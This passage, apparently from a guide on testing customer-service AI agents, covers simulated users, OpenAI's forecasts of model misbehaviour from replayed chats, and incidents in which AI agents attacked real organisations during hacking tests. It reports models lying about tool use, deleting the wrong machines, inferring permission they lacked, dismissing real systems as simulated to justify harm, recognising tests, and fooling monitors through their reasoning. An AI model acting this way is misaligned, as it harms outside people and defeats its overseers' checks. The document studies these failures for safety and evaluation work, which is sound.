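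*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on individual people instead. GPT-4o wrote a profile for each of 7,275 members of the public from their conversations with a chatbot. A profile contains instructions such as "use 'hmm' to show hesitation", each with examples from that person's messages. The examples are there to show how strong a habit should be, since a model given only the instruction tends to overdo it.

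A judge, also GPT-4o, then compared simulated conversations with the originals on five points. The average match rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched more than 93% of the time either way. On the other four points, which concern manner and style, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, but the simulated customer still failed to match the real one about two times in three.

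The researchers next gave these profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Averaged over the six models that played the customer, the agent's success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Results for individual customer models ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, so the average falls could easily be due to chance.

In one airline task, the ordinary simulated customer named two bookings to cancel and said to leave the other passengers alone. A terse simulated customer asked only to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, a customer who wanted compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent took this as a request to cancel. A developer can fix both failures by having the agent confirm what it is about to cancel.

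A third failure arguably came from the simulated customer. Its instructions were to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a hesitant profile made it agree to cancel at the first attempt. The researchers include such cases in the drop in scores, so realistic style accounts for only part of the drop. They also had no people do these tasks, so nobody knows whether the new scores are closer to the true ones.

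The hand-written personalities that many tests give simulated customers can be worse than none. Llama 3 added stage directions such as sobbing when told that it was "extremely distraught", while GPT-4o just said it was upset. When Zhu and colleagues removed such instructions, the agent's success rate on shop tasks rose with all six models, by up to 16.7 points. Simulated customers can therefore make an agent's score too low by being melodramatic or too high by being pleasant.

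### Checking a simulated customer

A good score for realism doesn't guarantee a useful test. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, ending the conversation early or favouring one agent, then tried four existing ways of scoring simulators. None detected more than six faults, and the one they adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed the favouritism, though it changed the agents' ranking.

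Their own method caught all ten faults, but the same team had designed them. The tasks involved building things such as apps and games, so results may differ for customer service. Still, these findings are a good reason not to treat any score on a realism index as a pass mark.

A shop can test its simulated customers by planting its own faults in the agent. If the customers are supposed to notice a missing refund, the shop can give them an agent that never pays refunds and count how many complain. If most of them thank the agent and leave, their approval of the real agent is little evidence that the agent works.

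Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. With about 160 conversations of each kind, a shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. To detect a gap half that size, it would need roughly four times as many.

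## Forecasting live misbehaviour from simulated deployment

Simulated customers write too much and cooperate too readily, so a failure rate measured with them can be far from the live rate. To avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI started from real conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an older model. They had a newer model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved, a method they call deployment simulation. The count is a forecast of the new model's live behaviour, which OpenAI can check after release.

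When the live rate of a behaviour changed substantially, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one, and one was 21 times too low.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything that came after each one.
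2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the graders, which are instructions for a language model that labels each reply, and use the share of replies with each label as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a shop wants to change the model behind its refund agent. It takes 100,000 customer messages from the old agent's conversations, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and has the new model reply. If 20 of the replies promise a refund that the agent hasn't made, the shop forecasts 20 false promises per 100,000 live replies. Because the messages come from real customers, the shop doesn't need a model to imitate them. Real conversations also look less like tests, and GPT-5.2 took the simulated ones for tests about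 as rarely as live ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary chat. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

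The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecast before they had the live results. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterwards. Even for GPT-5.4, they improved the simulation after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's older test sets, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the 20 behaviours. The other was to assume that the new model's live rate would match the previous model's.

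Both methods covered 13 live rates that changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the older test sets 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 changes in the nine behaviours both methods covered, and the older test sets on 16.

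Three of the older test sets' six misses concern extremist content. No model produced any on those prompts, so the tests didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without the ties, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10. Still, a test that can't register a change has a real weakness. The live rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, and the simulation did show a rise, though only from 0.8 to 1.3.

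The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

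The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The live rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the result. A company that had seen this forecast before release could have kept the old model.

Across the three forecast releases, predicted and live rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published data, GPT-5.4's live rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old live rates. Both were typically off by a factor of roughly 1.5, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the same median error across all the forecasts. An error of that size turns a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or about 7.

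The researchers had registered a stricter comparison in advance. If K of N live replies misbehave and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's loss is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A forecast has a high loss if it gave the live count a very low probability, so lower is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher because of two bad forecasts, for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without those two, the simulation would have had the lower average, but almost any method looks better without its two worst results.

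The comparison with the older test sets is also weaker than it first appeared. The forecasts the team filed on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, did not significantly beat either baseline. The revised forecasts of 20 April clearly beat the older test sets (p = 0.006). The team then found errors in its data, including one in how it had calculated the test sets' estimates, and the corrected result was only just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

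The forecasts beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the 11 because developers most need to catch them. But developers can't know before release which behaviours' rates will change that much, so they can't use the forecasts for those alone.

A model's live rate also changes over time. For a typical behaviour, it varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation comes from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which makes sense for a shop too. A forecast based on October's customers could be wrong for January, when people return Christmas presents.

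### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though the arithmetic were a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2.

An error like this has two possible sources. The test environment may differ from production, or people may talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate these, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this extra simulation S and the live rate L. Then

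L / F = (L / S) × (S / F).

L and S differ only in the environment, so L / S is the environment error. S and F differ only in the conversations, so S / F is the conversation error.

For calculator hacking, L / F is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, no behaviour's error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold, so S was at most about 4.3 per 100,000. The environment error was therefore at least eightfold, meaning that GPT-5.4 showed the behaviour at least eight times as often in production as in the simulation, even on conversations from the same release. Most of the other large errors also came mainly from the environment.

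The errors can cancel as well as multiply. If the environment makes a forecast three times too low and the old conversations make it three times too high, the forecast is right by luck, and the next one may be badly wrong.

The researchers had generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They suspect this was the main cause, and have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can repair a test environment but can't stop customers' behaviour from changing from month to month.

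A developer can also measure the environment error before release by simulating the old model and comparing the results with its live record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes simulating GPT-5.5 on its own ChatGPT conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour, and several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. A shop with an agent already in live use could do the same to measure part of the factor k, the ratio of the live failure rate to the simulated one (see the earlier section on moving an agent to live systems).

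Another remedy is to compare the new model's simulated rate with an earlier model's simulated rate, rather than its live one. The simulation gave harassment rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicted almost no change. Comparing the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 would have suggested a fall of a third. The live rate rose by 13%. The direction scores above use this kind of comparison between simulations, and OpenAI also used it for GPT-5.6. It works if the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which a developer can't fully check until the new model is live.

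Checking a forecast also requires the same measurements before and after release. In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't fairly check them, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.6 card estimated 8.6 for the next model but found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the drop probably came from the change in measurement.

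### What the graders can miss

Every rate in the study is calculated from graders' labels, so the forecasts depend on the graders' accuracy. Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison fair, but the rates can still be wrong. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, more than the entire live rate of several behaviours in the study. A real doubling from 2 to 4 cases per 100,000 would then look like a rise from 12 to 14.

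Some graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate can fall even if its behaviour hasn't improved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought (CoT) is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the forecasting study, told the news outlet Transformer that he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought.

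### Misbehaviour too rare for the sample

OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day at a service with 100 million daily conversations.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still, because no grader for them exists yet. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind. They conclude that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 cases, and they assume their search would detect any kind with at least ten. The only evidence for this assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That behaviour was unusually common,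 so this is weak evidence that the search can find rare ones.

One solution is to simulate dangerous situations, such as the lost payment confirmations described earlier, more often than they occur in live use, and then adjust the failure rate for how rare they really are. If the refund agent pays again after 5% of simulated lost confirmations, and one live payment in 10,000 loses its confirmation, the overall rate is one double payment in 200,000. The researchers propose this for future work. It only helps with dangers someone has already thought of, and OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, for the rarest and most serious dangers.

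### Forecasts from public conversations

All the comparisons above come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat them because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers would usually have to grade without seeing the chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be chance.

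*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in tests using public conversations at about its live rate, although the conversations were two to three years old. But covering 95% of the estimates requires a margin of about elevenfold in either direction, so an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a live rate anywhere from 1 to 110.

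Forecasts were least accurate for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the average 3.6-fold error they give for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. Larger errors for agent behaviours are still plausible, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. A shop could learn little from such conversations about how an agent handles a refund over ten tool calls.

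They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of the conversations, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that ordinary chat reveals serious risks or that both methods mostly measure general quality.

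Researchers are also trying to forecast a model's misbehaviour without running it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark with 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. The forecaster estimates the probability that further training on a given set will make a given failure significantly more common, and it does well above chance. This could help a developer reject bad training data, but it doesn't estimate how often a failure will occur in live use.

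### Agents with write access

OpenAI has applied the method to agents, using its own employees' coding tasks and simulated tools. Its monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, predicted that it would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is probably the best evidence so far that the method works for agents that can change things. But the test was easier than a forecast for a completely new model, because some of the conversations used in the simulation came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

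In one live case, a user allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

The simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks. OpenAI counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra. The PocketOS deletion began with such a search, so a company that keeps credentials on the agent's machine might be worse off with Astra despite its lower total.

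These simulations regenerate only the final turn of each task. That turn can include many tool calls, but it always starts from a situation that an earlier agent created. Suppose a new refund agent tends to pay before checking the order. If the old agent always checked first, most of the saved conversations already contain the check, so the new agent's habit will rarely show. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. They don't report whether this holds for long tasks in which an agent's later actions depend on its own earlier ones.

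The forecasts also count flagged actions without measuring the damage they cause. If the monitor gives a false claim and a deleted database the same level, each adds one to the total. OpenAI warns that results from its own employees' tasks don't directly measure safety for outside users, who work on different things.

A shop could still use such a forecast to decide how much money to put at risk. Suppose the simulation predicts 10 wrong refunds per 100,000 sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day and $50 a refund, the shop would lose $50 a day to one wrong refund. If the forecast were too low by the same factor as the one for calculator hacking, the shop would make about 21 wrong refunds a day and lose about $1,050. The daily cap on refunds described earlier would apply in both cases, so the shop shouldn't raise it just because the forecast is low.

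## When an agent misjudges whether its environment is real

An agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation can do real damage. When an agent recognises a simulation, it may act differently from how it would in live use, so its test results can mislead the people who rely on them.

### Four incidents during Anthropic's security tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how good it is at hacking. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online.

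Anthropic began looking for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, which took place in January in a set of runs that the July search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

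| Model | How it described the real target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records | The company's server stopped responding |
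| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name | Entered one company's systems and copied files | The model stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate counts every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so it doesn't measure how often a model attacks a real company once it gets online. The models had also been told to hack something, and they ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A refund agent has no reason to break into anything, but it could easily make the same kind of mistake about whether a payment is real.

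### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program that runs the model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Since the prompt had ruled out internet access, Claude arguably acted reasonably in treating whatever it found as part of the exercise.

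By the end of August, Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty setup. In September, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said about them.

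Some of the best evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each tool result Mythos 5 had seen during its incident, without the rest of the run, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. It described the results as part of the simulation at 72% of steps and didn't address the question at 27%.

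The comparison is not quite even, because the fresh copies were asked directly whether the systems were real and the original model was not. That could explain why the original model so often didn't address the question, but not why it called so many real systems simulated.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would not be okay. It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. A model learns from text collected before its release, so the real date can look fake to it. When security scanners later installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

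Training may have encouraged models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations and the assumption is usually right during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that a website was fake. In one case, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found no single root cause, but extra training on tasks designed to teach boundaries reduced biased reasoning.

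A habit like this is a problem for any team that tests on simulated connectors first, because the tests are useful only if the agent acts in simulation roughly as it would in production.

### What stopped the models in re-runs

To find out what drove the models' actions, Anthropic edited the record of each incident at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. For Opus 4.7, it chose the point when the model had found the real company and added one of three pieces of information.

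| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change something, scan the system or get past a login | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

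Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, 89% of the model's answers described the company as real and 75% claimed permission. The model had apparently inferred permission because the company shared the fictional target's name and had a reachable website. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Without prompting, it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

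The notice worked better than the 23% alone indicates, because nearly all the remaining actions were reads, and attempts to do anything more than read fell by nine tenths. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs of each version. If so, by the rule of three, the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 6%.

Mythos 5 reacted differently. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Telling the model plainly that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of re-runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

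Anthropic also tried a message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did.

Only the internal research model stopped unprompted, which in July had looked like a sign that newer models behave better. In re-runs from the same point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. When Anthropic then gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time, within four turns of discovering that its intended target had gone offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the setup prevented it.

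Most of these experiments began partway through a run in which the model had already worked for hours, sometimes on a harmful plan. In the longer experiments, another model made up the replies from outside systems. Given these limits, Anthropic trusts the comparisons between versions more than the rates themselves.

### What to tell an agent about its environment

Labeling a system only as real or simulated gives weak protection, because Opus 4.7 carried on even though it knew its target was real. Permission was the deciding factor, so a refund agent's instructions should specify what it may do, for example "You may refund up to $50 on this shop's orders. Do not contact any other system." In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

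Telling an agent that everything is simulated is riskier than telling it nothing. If the statement is true, the agent may act less carefully than it would with real customers, and if it is false, the agent can use it to justify actions that have real effects. Suppose a shop's prompt says that all payments are simulated, and a developer then connects a live key by mistake. An agent testing the refund limit might try to refund $4,000. If the payment provider's reply looks genuine, the agent could conclude, as Mythos 5 did, that it is in an elaborate simulation.

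An instruction such as "treat every refund as real" avoids this problem, and the shop can use the same words before and after the launch. The shop would have to test whether the instruction works as well as an outright prohibition.

The position of the instruction matters too. If the prompt mentions the refund limit only at the beginning, the agent may make five tool calls before it issues a refund. The router could repeat the limit in each tool result. A reminder probably loses its effect more slowly in a short conversation about a lamp than it did for Mythos 5, which had already taken hundreds of steps.

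The agent also needs a working way to give up, such as the handover to an employee suggested earlier for refused calls.

Software that monitors the agent can inherit the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A shop's monitor should therefore rely on the router, not the agent, to determine whether a call went to a live connector.

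Instructions remain a second line of defence. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. A check before each run, as described in the section on keeping connectors off, could have found the open connection.

### Tests that used the live internet on purpose

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it got around limits in its own browsing tool or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations.

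During a form-filling exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for two months (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). The model's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, according to an AFP story quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

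A false tip doesn't clearly fall under any of those headings. A team that lists prohibited actions has to foresee every harmful one, whereas a team that keeps connectors off by default only has to list the actions it wants the agent to take. A copy of the police form on a test server would have tested the same skill, and no detective would have received the tip. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

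The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case in late July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade the volunteer in charge of a public software project to accept harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

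AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. An agent tested without internet access may fail only because it lacks a tool, which can make the model look less dangerous than it is. Allowing access gives a fairer measurement but puts people outside the test at risk. AISI had considered that risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough as models improved.

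AISI now intends to justify internet access case by case instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises. If a test needs only certain tools, providing local copies would preserve most of the realism. Limiting agents to a list of permitted websites can still allow harm, because some sites allow both downloading and publishing. The agents did much of their harm on GitHub, where programmers also get their tools.

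Live access can spoil the measurements too. One agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not independent. With simulated connectors, AISI could have reset everything between runs.

AISI could not yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. A faulty prompt led some of them to think the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed.

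### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it three ways in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using live ChatGPT conversations and traditional tests of skill and behaviour.

| What the researchers counted | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model reads the whole record and labels it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
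| The model's own reasoning says that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in tests of alignment |
| The model's own reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy that did the labelling relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the live conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

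The top row shows what the model can detect when asked, not whether it did so while working. The second row suggests that it often didn't, but that row counts only awareness the model put into words, so the true figure could be higher.

Real customers can look like tests to an agent. At a rate of 5.38%, a shop with 10,000 live sessions a day would have 538 that looked like tests. If the shop also ran 50 simulated complaints a night and the agent recognised them all, only 8.5% of the sessions that looked like tests would be tests. An agent that took less care in such sessions would mostly be taking less care with real customers. The rate for refund requests may well be lower, since they don't look much like homework.

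### How recognition biases a failure rate

If an agent recognises a test, the measured failure rate may be too low because the agent behaves more carefully than it would in production, or too high because it decides that nothing is at stake and takes less care.

There is some evidence for each effect. When asked a follow-up question during its incident, Mythos 5 admitted in 13% of its answers that it might be doing real harm. The figure was 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. These figures cover only what the model said, not what it did, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large. The excuses about fake websites in training are evidence of the opposite effect, where a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real.

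Let a be the share of simulated runs in which the agent recognises the test, T its failure rate in those runs, and L its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. The simulated failure rate is then

aT + (1 − a)L.

If the agent believes nearly all live sessions are real, the live failure rate is about L. The example in the table assumes that the agent recognises 96% of the simulated runs as simulated and that L is 1%.

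| Agent's behaviour in tests it recognises | T | Simulated failure rate | Live failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful | 0.2% | 0.23% | 1% |
| The same | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Less careful | 5% | 4.8% | 1% |

The shop sees only the simulated failure rate. If that rate is 1%, the live rate could in principle be anything from 0 to 25%. It could reach 25% if the agent never fails when it recognises a test, because all its failures then fall in the other 4% of runs.

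Making the tests harder to recognise narrows this range considerably. If the agent recognised only 10% of the simulated runs, a simulated rate of 1% would mean a live rate of at most 1.1%. The live rate could still be close to zero, because all the failures could come from tests that the agent recognised and treated carelessly. Less recognisable tests therefore mainly protect against false reassurance.

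### Why Anthropic doubts its own replications

Anthropic later simulated the incidents to compare its models. One simulation was a hacking exercise on a realistic simulated internet, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model.

In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had stated that the systems or the people it dealt with were fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors.

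One explanation is that the models spotted real flaws in the simulation, such as supposedly human messages written by a language model, in which case they might well behave properly on a real system. Another is that they were drawn to the harmful action and looked for an excuse, and they might find the same excuse on a real system. Both explanations predict the same result in a simulation, because the excuse is true there.

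In the live incident, Mythos 5 called real systems simulated, and hints to the contrary didn't change its actions, which supports the second explanation for that model. Anthropic leaves the question open for the two newer models. It notes that they concluded they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and caused less harm even when they reached that conclusion.

The 82% also does not predict live behaviour. Another model ran the exercise and tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised all the rates. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear permissions. The gap between 82% and about 32% is more informative than either number, though Anthropic is wary of ranking its models precisely on these tests.

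A separate set of simulated tasks suggests that the problem isn't limited to hacking. Anthropic gave the models programming and data work that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An agent working on a shop's software could also try to cross the boundary when its task needs something outside its sandbox.

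Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

### Finding out what gives a simulation away

A shop can check how recognisable its simulation is by mixing 50 real conversations with 50 simulated ones and asking a model to label each and explain why. If the model gets 90 right, its explanations will probably point to the clues, such as customers named Test, orders that are all for one lamp, or complaints in perfect paragraphs. The developer can fix these and repeat the test with new conversations.

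Starting from real customers' messages avoids many of these clues. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three of their awareness measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates.

The shop can also check whether its own agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. It could run the same 300 complaints twice, once as usual and once with an obvious clue, such as a customer email address ending in "example.com". If the agent makes 3 wrong refunds in the first run and 12 in the second, it is probably less careful when it recognises a test. If the counts are similar, either recognition has little effect or the agent had already recognised the ordinary version as a test, and the labelling exercise can help tell which.

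A more realistic simulation also makes it harder for an agent to notice when it has reached a live system by accident. In July, Anthropic pointed out that hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the exercise has ended. As simulated shops improve, a refund agent will be less and less able to judge from a genuine-looking payment page whether the money is real.
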